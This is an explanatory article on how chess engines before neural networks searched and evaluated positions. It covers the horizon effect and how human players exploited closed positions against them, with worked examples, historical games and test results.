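# Anti-computer chess strategy and the horizon effect before neural-network engines

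## How did chess engines choose their moves before neural networks?

Anti-computer chess strategy is the practice of choosing moves because chess programs handle the resulting positions badly, even if other moves are objectively as good or better. Strong players used it from the late 1970s until about 2008. The programs they faced could calculate far more than any person, and more quickly and accurately, but the best programs reached master level only in the early 1980s and drew level with the best humans only in the late 1990s. Players steered for positions where locked pawns kept the two sides' pieces apart and nothing decisive happened for a long time, because calculation was of little use there. They also profited from the horizon effect, a fault that produces bad moves when something decisive lies just past the point where the program stops calculating.

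Engines, the programs that choose chess moves, shared a method in this period that goes back to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that the starting position has about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations, which would take a machine more than 10⁹⁰ years to calculate at a million a second. The program therefore has to stop before the end of the game. It plays through the possible moves to a limited depth, scores each position it reaches there, and works backwards from the scores to choose a move.

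### Minimax and alpha-beta search

The method of working backwards is called minimax. Scores above zero favour White and scores below zero favour Black, so White assumes that Black will answer each move with the reply that gives the lowest score, and picks the move for which that score is highest. Shannon illustrated this with three White moves and three Black replies to each. The lowest score in each of the three rows below is his, and the other six scores are invented to fill out the example.

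| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | +3 | −7 | +8 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +2 | +5 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the best position for White, +8, but Black will choose the second reply instead, which leaves White seven points down. Move A guarantees White at least +1, far more than any other move, so White plays A. On a deeper tree, minimax repeats the same two steps back to the current position, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

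Full minimax scores all nine positions, while alpha-beta search reaches the same answer after scoring only six. It first scores the three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White +1. It then turns to B, where the first reply scores +3, so B could still be better than A. The second reply scores −7, and the search drops B without scoring the third. The third score could not change the choice, because Black can already hold White to −7 after B and White can get +1 from A. The first reply to C scores −6, so the search skips the other two.

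The same test works for the other side. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives the example of a small tree three plies deep, where a ply is one move by one side. In that tree, the search has already found a reply for the opponent that holds the first player to a score of 5. It then tries a different reply and finds that it lets the first player reach 6. The opponent would never choose that reply, so the search can skip the first player's other options there. Alpha and beta are the two running limits, one for what each side has already secured.

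How much this saves depends on the order in which the search tries the moves. If it had looked at B first, then C, then A, each move would have turned out better than the last and the search would have had to score all nine positions. If it had started with A and happened on Black's best reply to B straight away, five would have been enough. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that five is the minimum here. For a tree with *W* moves in every position and a depth of *D* plies, the formula that Marsland quotes from them for the smallest possible number of end positions is

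$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round *D*/2 up and down. Full minimax needs $W^D$.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. At 12 plies, or six moves by each side, full minimax has to score 35¹² end positions, about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. Alpha-beta at its best has to score 2 × 35⁶ − 1, about 3.7 × 10⁹. A million positions a second is a convenient round speed for converting these counts into time. At the top end, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to the company's history page *Deep Blue*.

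| Search to 12 plies | End positions | At 1 million a second | At 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full minimax | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 107,000 years | about 535 years |
| Alpha-beta at its best | 3.7 × 10⁹ | about 61 minutes | about 18 seconds |

Serious games of the period often allowed two hours for forty moves, an average of three minutes a move. At that pace, alpha-beta makes a 12-ply search practical on very fast hardware, while plain minimax is far too slow. Shannon, writing before anyone had published alpha-beta, estimated that a six-ply search would take about 10⁹ evaluations. At its best, alpha-beta can search twelve plies with less than four times as many.

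Even in the best case, though, two more plies multiply the work by 35, so the 18 seconds become nearly 11 minutes. This is why every engine stopped at some depth, however fast the machine, and why a machine ten times faster searched less than two plies deeper.

The best case requires an engine to always know which move to try first, and such an engine would have no need to search. Real engines still came surprisingly close. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) collected the published figures for several chess programs: Belle searched within a factor of 2.2 of the minimum, Hitech within 1.5, Phoenix within 1.4 and Zugzwang within 1.2. A program as efficient as Belle, running at Deep Blue's speed, would need about 40 seconds for the search in the table instead of 18. Plaat and colleagues warn that such figures look better at odd depths than at even ones,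 because an extra odd ply adds mostly positions where the search must try every move anyway and good ordering can't help. Real chess trees are also not uniform, so the table shows orders of magnitude and shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular engine.

Much of the good move ordering came from searching repeatedly. The engine searched one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that had come out best in the previous search. According to Marsland, early experimenters were surprised that this often took less time than searching straight to the full depth. Engines also kept a table of positions they had already examined, because different move orders often lead to the same position. In the chess program that Plaat and colleagues measured, recognising these repeats cut the minimum tree at 9 plies by a factor of four.

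Alpha-beta examines fewer positions than full minimax but returns exactly the same score at the same depth. Engines could look further ahead with selective search, which discards moves that look unpromising, but they risked discarding the best one.

### Static evaluation

The search described above relies on scores for the positions where it ends. Static evaluation supplies these scores without looking further ahead. Engines usually ran a short extra search first, mostly of captures, to avoid scoring a position halfway through an exchange of pieces. Scores are measured in pawns, so +1.5 means that White is better by the equivalent of a pawn and a half.

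Before neural networks, people wrote the scoring formula by hand. Shannon's specimen comes to this, where Δ means White's count minus Black's:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P$$
$$\qquad - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

The first line measures material by counting kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns and multiplying each count by a conventional value. The king's value is 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. The second line covers pawn structure and mobility. *D* counts doubled pawns (two of one colour on the same file), *S* backward pawns (left behind by their neighbours and hard to advance safely) and *I* isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). *M* is the number of legal moves. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates. He also listed an exposed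 king as a weakness but gave no value for it. A programmer could add, for example, a penalty of 0.3 for each pawn missing from the shelter in front of a king.

Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, and the other pieces and pawns are equal in number. White is then "the exchange" up, which means having a rook for a bishop or knight. With these values, the exchange is worth 5 − 3 = 2. White also has two isolated pawns and Black has none, which subtracts 1.0. White has 27 legal moves and Black has 33, which subtracts another 0.6. One pawn is missing in front of White's king, which subtracts 0.3 more. The total is 2 − 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.1, a tiny advantage to White. The three positional defects together don't quite cancel the material gain, and this was normal. Marsland describes evaluation functions as set up so that material dominates all the positional factors.

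Much of what a strong player knows about a position has to fit into those smaller terms. Shannon relied on the search to handle combinations and forced sequences, and on the evaluation to account for long-term advantages, which last for more moves than the search covers. If a plan takes twenty moves to produce a result and the search stops after six, the plan can influence the engine's choice only through a feature that is present at move six and that a programmer has thought to reward.

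Programmers added many such features. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis on an engine that learned its own evaluation, describes the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish, the strongest engine at that time. The function had nine parts, including bonuses for piece placement, king safety, threats, and safe empty squares on a player's own side. Its measure of mobility was also more refined than Shannon's count of legal moves, since a bishop got no credit for squares that an enemy pawn controlled. Stockfish in 2015 was much stronger than the engines that people had still been able to beat, so their evaluations were probably cruder.

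Programmers also had a reason to keep evaluation simple, because the engine runs it at an enormous number of positions and each added term slows the search and so reduces its depth. For years, greater depth was worth more than the added terms. At the 1980 world computer championship, the fast special-purpose machine Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland regarded this as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. However, the evidence came from one program beating another, and a human opponent could look for positions where the missing knowledge mattered more.

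Those positions usually had to do with pawns. Pawns move straight ahead but capture diagonally, so two opposing pawns that meet head-on block each other. In a closed position, these locked pawns obstruct the lines along which bishops, rooks and queens move. In one common structure, White pawns on d4 and e5 face Black pawns on d5 and e6, and none of the four can advance. A pawn break is a pawn move that opens lines in such a structure, usually by attacking a locked pawn so that a capture follows. Here Black can play a pawn to c5, attacking d4, or to f6, attacking e5, and White can prepare to push a pawn to f5, attacking e6. The result often depends on which side is first to make its break with its pieces ready to support it.

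A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the files next to it. Only pieces can stop it from reaching the far end of the board and becoming a queen, so it grows more dangerous as it advances. An evaluation function can give it a bonus for each square it has advanced. The search may end well before the point where the pawn either gets through or is stopped.

### The opening book

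Engines mostly played the first moves of a game without searching. They used an opening book, a store of opening moves taken largely from human practice, until the opponent left the stored lines or the line ran out. Shannon had suggested storing a few hundred standard openings and remarked that this is hardly cheating, since masters also play openings from memory. In 1977, 14 of the 16 programs at the second world computer championship had a book. Many programs looked up the position rather than the sequence of moves, so an opponent who wanted to get them out of the book had to play a move it did not contain, and couldn't just play familiar moves in an unusual order.

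Shannon foresaw that if a program always made the same move in the same position, an opponent who beat it once could repeat the win indefinitely. He suggested choosing at random among moves with nearly equal scores and varying the openings. The underlying problem, which he considered the chief weakness of such a machine, was that it did not learn from its mistakes and improved only when somebody improved the program. He had no practical remedy for this.

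### Elo ratings

Claims about how strong an engine was, or how much a strategy helped against it, usually come in Elo ratings. A rating is a number that predicts results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player's expected score per game is 0.50 against an opponent with the same rating, 0.64 with a lead of 100 points, 0.76 with a lead of 200, and 0.91 with a lead of 400. A player who is 100 points stronger should therefore win a six-game match by about 3.8 to 2.2, but the weaker player could easily win a game or two, or with luck the match. After each event, a player's rating goes up if they scored more than expected and down if they scored less.

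Engines climbed quickly on this scale. Belle earned a United States master rating in 1983, and in August 1989 Deep Thought won a prize for the first program to reach 2500 on the American list, roughly the level at which a player can hope to become a grandmaster. By 1997 the best machine and the best human were close in strength. Lai estimates that Kasparov examined no more than three to five positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, but Deep Blue won their six-game match by only two wins to one, with three draws.

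Ratings have two limits as a measure of play against engines. A rating is meaningful only within the group of players whose games produced it, so a rating from games between engines is not directly comparable with a human one. The formula also assumes that a player's strength is the same against every opponent. A player with an effective anti-computer strategy is an exception, and should score better against engines than against humans with the same rating, provided both ratings come from games against people.

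## What is the horizon effect, and does deeper search remove it?

An engine that stops calculating at a set depth has only its static evaluation to judge how the rest of the game would go. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, named the resulting errors the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced them to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that ends the search. In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), he set out the details and argued that whatever the evaluation can't detect at the search limit does not exist for the program.

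His simplest case is a search one ply deep. White is behind in material but can even the count by taking a rook with the queen. The program finds no other move as good, so it takes the rook, and Black then takes the queen.

### Quiescence search

The standard remedy for this is quiescence search. When the main search reaches its limit, the program tries the captures available to the side to move, then the other side's captures in reply, and so on until neither side gains by capturing again. At each step, the side to move may also stop and accept the static score, since a player doesn't have to capture. In the example above, this extra search finds that Black can take the queen, so the score drops by nine points and the program doesn't take the rook.

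Captures suit the extra search because they soon run out. If it tried every move, it would grow as fast as the main search and have no limit. Marsland describes some versions that follow a single complicated exchange and others that try every capture and every reply to a check. Ideally, he writes, the search would also include some checks, and advances by passed pawns close to promotion, but programs often tried these only in simple endgames. He thought the methods of 1991 still dealt badly with threats of mate and with forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

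A program with quiescence search therefore considers every move before the depth limit, but almost nothing except captures after it. Berliner saw that the program can push a problem from the main search into the quiescence search by inserting moves that use up depth. If the problem doesn't involve an immediate capture, the score no longer reflects it, even though the problem remains on the board.

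### Delaying a loss

Berliner used the term "negative horizon effect" for cases where the horizon effect produces "diversions which ineffectively delay an unavoidable consequence". His main example is a trapped bishop. Friedel (2020) retells the example in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which first appeared in a German computer chess magazine in 1983.

A Black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then attacks it again by pushing a pawn from c5 to c4, and it has no safe square. White can also advance a pawn from e4 to e5, attacking a knight on f6. A human player sees at a glance that the bishop is lost. The program searches three plies and then tries captures. In the notation below, B, N and R stand for bishop, knight and rook, and a move without a letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, and three dots mean that Black is moving.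 The scores use Shannon's piece values.

| Three-ply line | What quiescence search adds | White's material gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 | 2...bxc4 | −2 |
| 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6 | Black may retake on f6 | 0 or −1 |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | nothing | −1 |

In the top line, the pawn has already reached c4 when the main search ends. Quiescence search finds that White gets only a pawn for the bishop, a loss of two points. In the bottom line, the moves 1.e5 dxe5 have used up two plies, so the search ends with the bishop on b3 and Black's pawn still on c5. Black should push the pawn to c4 next, but quiescence search doesn't try the push because it isn't a capture. The bishop therefore counts as safe, and White seems to have lost only a pawn. Black can do no better against 1.e5 within three plies, so the program plays 1.e5.

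One move later the bishop is still trapped and White is a pawn down. Berliner had no doubt that the program, searching again, would now give up its rook for Black's bishop with 2.Rxd7 Nxd7, followed by 3.Bb3. This trade loses two points, less than the three he counted for losing the bishop outright. If White still gets a pawn for the bishop, both choices lose two points and a small positional term decides between them. White then loses the bishop anyway after 3...c4 4.Bxc4 bxc4. It has now lost five points, but would have lost only two by accepting the bishop's loss at the start. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

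Friedel also tested positions on the home chess computers of the early 1980s. In one position, Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many machines instead pushed four pawns, one after another, into the path of the bishop that was attacking the rook. The bishop took all four, and the game was a draw.

In another of his positions, a player could cause the effect on purpose. White has a king and bishop against a king, two pawns and a knight that is stuck in the corner on h1. If White takes the knight, Black's king goes to d4 and the pawns win. Friedel, playing White against the CC Sensory 9, a popular machine, on one of its lower levels, instead moved his king away from the knight with 1.Kf3. The machine could have won with 1...Ke5, but its search showed that White would then take the knight. It pushed a pawn to c4 instead, White's bishop took the pawn, and these two plies moved the loss of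 the knight past its search limit. Two moves later it gave up its other pawn for the same reason, and without pawns Black could not win.

This worked only because the king stepped away from the knight. If the king had stayed next to it, Friedel explains, the machine would have found that it was losing the knight whatever it did, made no attempt to save it, and won with its pawns. The loss had to be within the search depth, but close enough to the limit that a pawn sacrifice could delay it beyond that depth.

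### Taking a gain too early

Berliner thought earlier writers had largely overlooked the opposite fault, which he called the positive horizon effect. Here the program takes a small gain within its search depth although a larger one would come later, or it arranges its moves so that a gain appears at the search limit and vanishes on the next move.

In one example, White has a bishop, a knight and a passed pawn on d6, and Black has a knight that guards d7. The program again searches three plies. If it pushes the pawn to d7, Black has to give up the knight for it or let it become a queen. This trade gains White two points, and no other first move gains anything within three plies. But White is then left with a bishop and knight against a bare king, which is the hardest of the basic checkmates and can take more than thirty accurate moves.

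White's right plan is to move the bishop to e5 and then to d4, which Black can't prevent. The pawn then becomes a queen without Black being able to trade the knight for it. This happens on the seventh ply at the earliest, because White needs two bishop moves and two pawn moves, with three Black replies in between. Berliner says that even a five-ply search could not be expected to find it.

Another example is closer to the slow manoeuvring of later anti-computer games. White can open the h-file at any time by exchanging a pair of pawns, and Black cannot prevent it. A human would first bring a rook to h1, and perhaps double rooks on the file, before opening it. A program that searches three plies exchanges pawns at once, because its rook then reaches h1 on the third ply and the evaluation awards a bonus for controlling an open file. Black's reply, a rook to h8, removes most of the advantage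 but falls outside the search. In the better order, with the rook move first, Black's rook reaches h8 within the search and the bonus is smaller, so the program chooses the worse order.

Berliner doubted that programmers could fix this by adding a rule that human players learn, which is not to open a file until they are ready to use it. Whether a player is "ready" depends on the position, and good players misjudge it too.

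The program can also pursue an advantage it cannot keep. In a five-ply example, White wants a knight on e5, but Black can always drive it away by moving a pawn to d6. The program first exchanges a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and the knight lands on e5 on the fifth. The search ends there and the evaluation credits White with a fine central knight, so White commits to two exchanges for a knight that must retreat on the next move.

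Quiescence search, as programs used it in 1974, could not help with any of this because it settled only the material count. Programs added the bonus for the open file or the central knight to the score without testing whether it would last. Berliner attributed the delaying moves to having different rules before and after the search limit, and he believed that using the same rules throughout would stop them. He attributed taking a real gain too soon mostly to a lack of knowledge, since the program could not recognise that the gain would still be available later and might grow.

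### Search extensions

Programmers' other fixes searched deeper in selected places. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program and Northwestern University's program extended every new best line by two plies to check whether the reason for preferring it still held. This works in the trapped-bishop example. After 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3, the extra plies include Black's pawn push to c4, so the score falls and the program rejects 1.e5. The method fails when the threat takes two moves to carry out. Berliner called it a stop-gap and printed a position for doubters to try on their own programs. He added that few people had noticed the problem because the best programs of the time played at a level where two-move threats were rare.

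Check extensions, which search one ply deeper for every check in the line, deal with a very common kind of delay. A player in check has to respond, even if they could otherwise capture the opponent's queen. In the forum post *Re: What is horizon effect?*, Robert Hyatt (2006), who wrote the engines Cray Blitz and Crafty, explains that a program can therefore keep giving check until the loss of its queen falls outside the search.

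A check and its reply use two plies, and the check extension adds one back. It therefore takes roughly twice as many checks to push the same loss past the horizon, but enough checks can still do so. Delays that don't involve check, such as Black's pawn sacrifices in Friedel's positions, get no extension.

Singular extensions were the more general answer. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* page, the idea came from a 1986 tournament game between two programs, Bebe and Lachex. They followed a long line in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither program's score showed who was winning until near the end, when both showed that Bebe was lost. Bebe's programmer, Tony Scherzer, remarked to Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later led the design of Deep Blue, that selectively extending the search had replaced the old idea of selectively discarding moves.

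Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) turned this into a rule that needs no chess knowledge. When a move looks good, the program searches the alternatives less deeply, only to check whether any of them scores within a set margin of it. If none does, the move is singular, and the program searches it more deeply. Sacrifices that delay a loss often leave the opponent a single good reply, so the rule tends to restore the depth they use up. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu credit this technique, more than speed, for their program ChipTest's victory in the 1987 North American championship.

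That was the inventors' judgement of their own program. Testing for singular moves takes time that the program could use to search everything a little deeper, and programmers who tried it in other engines often found that the lost time cancelled most of the gain. The rule also adds no depth when the opponent has two equally good replies to a delaying move, because neither is singular. It rarely applies in quiet positions where many moves are about equally good.

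Berliner proposed dropping the fixed depth. The program would stop at a position only when every term in its evaluation had settled. If a bishop was blocked by its own pawns, for example, the program would check whether the block was permanent. He admitted that the search would still need a practical limit on depth or time and that some error would remain, but he expected the error to be orders of magnitude smaller. His experimental program CAPS-II regularly looked ten plies ahead along a few lines, when the best programs searched five. It solved many tactical problems well, but it did not play a good complete game.

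### Does a deeper search cure it?

Berliner claimed that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the effect adequately, because examples are fairly easy to construct for any given depth. Marsland gives one for eight plies, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl. White's bishop on a1 attacks Black's queen on g7 along the long diagonal, and the queen can't step aside because Black's king is behind it. Black pushes pawns to b2, c3, d4 and e5 in turn, and the bishop takes each one. After these eight plies, the search ends with Black to move and the queen still on the board, so the program scores the line as four pawns lost and the queen saved.

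The example also shows why a deeper search helps. Black had a limited number of pawns to put in the way, and each one given up lost a point of material. A program accepts such sacrifices only while they total less than the loss they hide, so the delays run out unless they are free. In most positions of this kind, a deep enough search finds the right move. Deeper search confines the horizon effect to positions with longer delays, which are presumably rarer, but does not remove it.

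Friedel's positions support this. He says modern programs report a forced mate within a second or two in the position with the attacked rook. He had hoped to let readers play against a simulated 1983 machine on his web page, but the modern engine there won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move. This doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because a modern engine also has better extensions and a better evaluation.

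Programmers disagreed about how much to rely on speed. In a 1998 exchange quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page, Amir Ban, co-author of the engine Junior, rejected the advice to "just get faster". He thought that horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did, and that searching deeper in general was a poor way to reduce the damage. In 2006, Hyatt held that extensions reduce the effect but that nobody can eliminate it. Marsland had called it an unresolved defect in all programs, though less severe in those with a better quiescence search.

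Günther Schrüfer proved in a 1988 thesis, which the Chessprogramming wiki summarises, that under some conditions a deeper search gives worse answers than a shallow one. This can happen when the values of too many positions depend on a single move. In the simplest version, where final positions count only as won or lost and each position has *B* moves, the problem is avoided only if fewer than 1 in *B* of the positions off the main line depend on a single move. Engines did get stronger as they searched deeper, so chess as a whole doesn't seem to suffer badly from this. It could still matter in positions full of forced moves, where singular extensions add depth.

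### Hamann against IBM's machine, 1993

By the 1990s the machines were fast and had most of these repairs, but they still lost games because of the horizon effect. In February 1993 IBM's team took an early version of Deep Blue to Copenhagen, where it played several Danish players, including Svend Hamann, whose rating of 2322 was well below grandmaster level. The forum post *24 February 1993*, by JBNielsen, a programmer who had helped the Danish players prepare, gives the score of Hamann's rapid game.

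After Black's 37th move, material was level. White, the machine, had its king on g1, rook on f8, knight on d6 and pawns on a2, c4, d5, g2 and h2. Black had his king on g6, rook on a7, knight on c1 and pawns on a3, e5, f5, g7 and h7. White stood better because its pawns on c4 and d5 were both passed. The danger was that Black's knight was attacking the pawn on a2, which was all that held back Black's pawn on a3.

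The machine took two pawns in two moves. JBNielsen ran the game through Rybka 4, a much later engine, which gave these scores from White's side:

| Move | Machine's choice | Score | Better move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Rxf5 | 0.00 | Nb5 | +0.80 |
| 39 | Rxe5 | −3.22 | Rf3 | 0.00 |

On move 38, the machine, playing White, could have moved its knight to b5, attacking both the rook on a7 and the pawn on a3. Black could not then have taken on a2 without losing the rook. After 38.Rxf5 Nxa2, the machine could still have played 39.Rf3 and drawn by perpetual check. Instead it took the pawn on e5 and was a pawn ahead.

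The game went on 39...Nb4 40.Re6+ Kh5 41.Re5+ g5 42.Re1 a2 43.h3 a1=Q 44.Rxa1 Rxa1+. White had given up a rook for Black's a-pawn and was three points behind. Black won six moves later.

Rybka's scores come from searches of 9 to 11 plies, which is shallow for a modern engine, but its evaluation of 39.Rxe5 is easy to check by hand. Once the knight leaves a2, the pawn needs two more moves to become a queen, and White can stop it only by giving up the rook for it. The final count of three points is also close to Rybka's −3.22.

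The line from 39.Rxe5 to the capture of the rook is 12 plies long. Four of those plies are White's two checks and Black's replies, and without them the rook would fall on the eighth ply. The search could easily reach the two pawns, but the loss of the rook came several moves later and began with quiet moves by a knight and a pawn. According to JBNielsen, analysis after the game showed that the machine would have avoided the bad moves with only a few more seconds of thinking time. If so, a slightly deeper search would have prevented this error, as it would many others. But the machine lost this way to a player rated 2322 even though its designers had invented singular extensions and its hardware was among the fastest in the world.

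### Berliner's forecast

Berliner argued that programs of the existing type could never reach master level, citing the horizon effect and the other weaknesses he described. This was a reasonable conclusion at the time, because Greenblatt's program had reached a rating just below the median for tournament players soon after 1967, and no program since had held a higher one.

He also argued that searching deep enough would take too much computing time. In his experience, a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, if only to defend against long combinations. The best programs searched about five plies, and every two further plies took about 20 times as long, so going from 5 to 14 would multiply the time by about 700,000. He wanted programs to search less and evaluate more, and he pointed to tournaments in which programs that examined only selected moves had beaten those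 that examined every move.

The forecast failed within ten years, when Belle earned a master rating in 1983. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had begun building Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977, using what the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* calls the brute-force approach. They received a $5,000 prize for the rating from a fund that Berliner administered, as Marsland notes. By 1985 Berliner was leading the development of Hitech, which like Belle ran on special hardware and became one of the strongest alpha-beta programs of its day.

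Berliner's account of the fault was sound, but it did not support the forecast. A master rating reflects results over many games, and human masters miss things too, so a player can earn one without seeing every 14-ply threat. A program that hardly ever overlooked a short combination could win enough games to make up for those it lost to the horizon effect. Faster hardware reduced those losses further, but it did much less for another weakness Berliner had pointed out, the lack of any long-term plan.

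## Why did engines play closed positions badly?

The lack of a long-term plan mattered most in closed positions, where short tactics are rare and the result depends on slow preparation. Engines played these positions badly for three separate reasons, although people often blame the horizon effect. Some plans took more moves than the search covered. The static evaluation gave credit for space, mobility and material that locked pawns had made useless. And engines could not recognise that a position was impossible to win. All three can cause bad play without the delaying moves of Berliner's trapped-bishop example, in which the program pushes a loss past its search limit. A faster machine helps a lot with the first problem but little with the other two.

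### Plans longer than the search

A plan that succeeds on a player's tenth move takes 19 plies, because the opponent makes nine replies. A 14-ply search covers only the first seven of the ten moves. Suppose White can regroup behind locked pawns, open the g-file and win material on the tenth move. The engine compares the plan's first move, rook to g1, with queen to e2, a move with no particular purpose. The scores below are invented.

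| White's move | Score after 14 plies | Score after 19 plies |
|---|---|---|
| Rook to g1, starting the plan | +0.21 | +2.30 |
| Queen to e2 | +0.24 | +0.26 |

After 14 plies, the queen move and the rook move to g1 both lead to the same material and the same locked pawns. The engine plays the queen move because it scores 0.03 higher, which may only reflect that the rook has slightly fewer squares to go to from g1. Preparatory moves often lose such comparisons because they put pieces on squares that become useful only later.

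The engine starts a new search on its next turn, with no plan carried over from the last one. Even if it happened to play the rook move, the nine remaining moves would take 17 plies, which is still too many. It would have to play three of the ten moves by luck before the other seven, which take 13 plies, came within its search depth. Meanwhile, the opponent moves a bishop, the small terms in the evaluation change, and the highest-scoring move may be to put the queen back. Engines shuffled their pieces in closed positions because they had to move something and the available moves scored almost the same.

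In *Weaknesses of Chess Computers*, Bengtson describes an extreme example, a fast online game he played in 1998 against Hyatt's engine Crafty. Playing Black, he set up his pieces behind a row of pawns and then did little but move a rook back and forth. The pawns were not yet locked, so Crafty had several pawn breaks available. Between its pawn moves on moves 32 and 82, it made 26 queen moves, 17 rook moves and 6 king moves. After these 49 moves, only its rooks were on different squares than they had been after move 32.

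Move 82 was also White's last chance to stop Black from claiming a draw under the fifty-move rule. An engine that scores its position above zero and a draw as zero will look for a pawn move at that point, so the rule probably prompted Crafty's pawn push, rather than any plan. The game still ended in a draw, after all of White's pawns had become stuck. One fast game against a deliberately passive opponent doesn't show how common this was, but similar shuffling occurred at the highest level, in Kasparov's 2003 win over the engine X3D Fritz.

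The search limit also hides the opponent's plans. If a human attack needs ten moves, a 14-ply search detects the damage only when about seven moves remain. By then the engine may have moved its defenders to the wrong side of the board, and locked pawns slow their return.

Deeper search helps here, since a 19-ply search can find a 19-ply plan. But engines also need scores that rise as they get closer to winning. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) shows this with Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated engine of 2006, in the endgame of king and rook against a lone king. Without endgame tables, Rybka gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, when it searched four plies or more. Searching ten plies, it failed to win within fifty moves in 19 of 100 simulated games that started from positions where mate takes 16 moves.

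With a search of only two plies, the scores did rise as the game went on, and Rybka won every game. Those games began from random positions, most of which were probably easier than the ones that needed 16 moves, so the comparison is uneven. Later versions of Rybka did not have this fault, but the failures show that an engine can have a won position, correctly evaluate it as winning, and still make no progress.

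### Berliner's argument for global goals

Berliner had described aimless play of this kind in 1974. In his example, White has only a king and pawns, is a pawn ahead and can win easily. The programs of the day would search five plies and find that pushing a pawn from f6 to f7 loses it to Black's king. With nothing else to do, they would move their own king to e3, because the evaluation rewarded a central king. On the next move, the king would already be on its best square, but White has to move, so the king would step back to d2 or f3.

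Berliner called this hill-climbing. The program moves to the highest-scoring position it can reach, and from there it can only choose the move that lowers the score least. White wins by taking the king round the edge of the board, through a3, and into Black's position. A five-ply search covers only three White moves, and the king must first leave the centre, which lowers the score.

He argued that programs went wrong by using one search for both tactics and strategy. His design would run a tactical search first. If that found nothing, a separate part of the program would work out where each piece ought to stand. For the king, this would depend on the particular position as well as a general preference for the centre. No other pawns defend Black's pawns on the e- and g-files, so White's king should head for squares from which it can attack them. It could also be useful near White's own f-pawn.

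The program would then look for a route by moving only the White king, as if Black never replied. A king has at most 64 squares to visit, so finding a twelve-move route takes hardly more computation than finding a three-move one, while an ordinary search grows enormously with each extra move. The drawback is that Black does reply, and may block the route or use the time for something else. This matters less in a closed position, because the opponent often can't do much. Berliner admitted that a program that could switch between the two kinds of thinking would be hard to organise.

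Most later engines did without such a design. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Planning* page explains that ordinary alpha-beta programs don't really plan beyond seeking the best score within the search horizon. Programmers imitated planning with bonuses. An engine that gets one bonus for a rook on an open file and another for a rook on the seventh rank will often put the rook on the file first and then advance it, as a human would. This works without a deep search if each step raises the score and a programmer has thought of the plan in advance. It doesn't work for Berliner's king march, because the early steps lower the score.

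Berliner thought that engines' lack of global ideas often went unnoticed because most problems in chess are tactical. A human opponent could make this weakness much more visible by keeping the position closed.

### Advantages that locked pawns cancel

Even when the search covered the right moves, engines could misjudge closed positions, because the usual evaluation terms measured features that matter only if the position can open.

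Shannon's formula rewards mobility, so if White has 36 legal moves and Black has 26, White gets an extra point. In an open position this is reasonable, since more moves usually mean more threats. Behind locked pawns, White's ten extra moves may all be rook or queen moves along the back ranks that attack nothing. The engine could then score White as a full pawn better in an equal position. If only Black has a useful pawn break, White may even be worse.

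Evaluation functions also often rewarded the space that a chain of advanced pawns gives the pieces behind it, but this space is worth little if the pieces cannot get past the chain. Closed positions also change the relative value of the pieces. Shannon rated bishops and knights equally, but in a closed position the knight can jump over the pawns, while a bishop stuck behind its own pawns may take no part in the game.

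Searching deeper corrects these scores only if the search reaches a position where the difference changes the score, for example because a pawn break wins material. If the structure stays locked for another twenty plies, the engine applies the same faulty formula at the end of them. A better evaluation would have to give mobility and space less weight when neither side could open lines.

Programmers tested whether engines could find pawn breaks. In 1982 Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko published 24 test positions, 12 tactical and 12 in which the best move is a pawn break, also called a pawn lever. Marsland's *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* collects results for 21 programs, mostly from 1989, and compares them with earlier ones.

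| | Tactical positions solved | Pawn breaks found |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 programs | 208 of 252 (83%) | 116 of 252 (46%) |
| Cray Blitz | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Deep Thought | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Belle, in 1981 | 11 of 12 | 7.25 of 12 |

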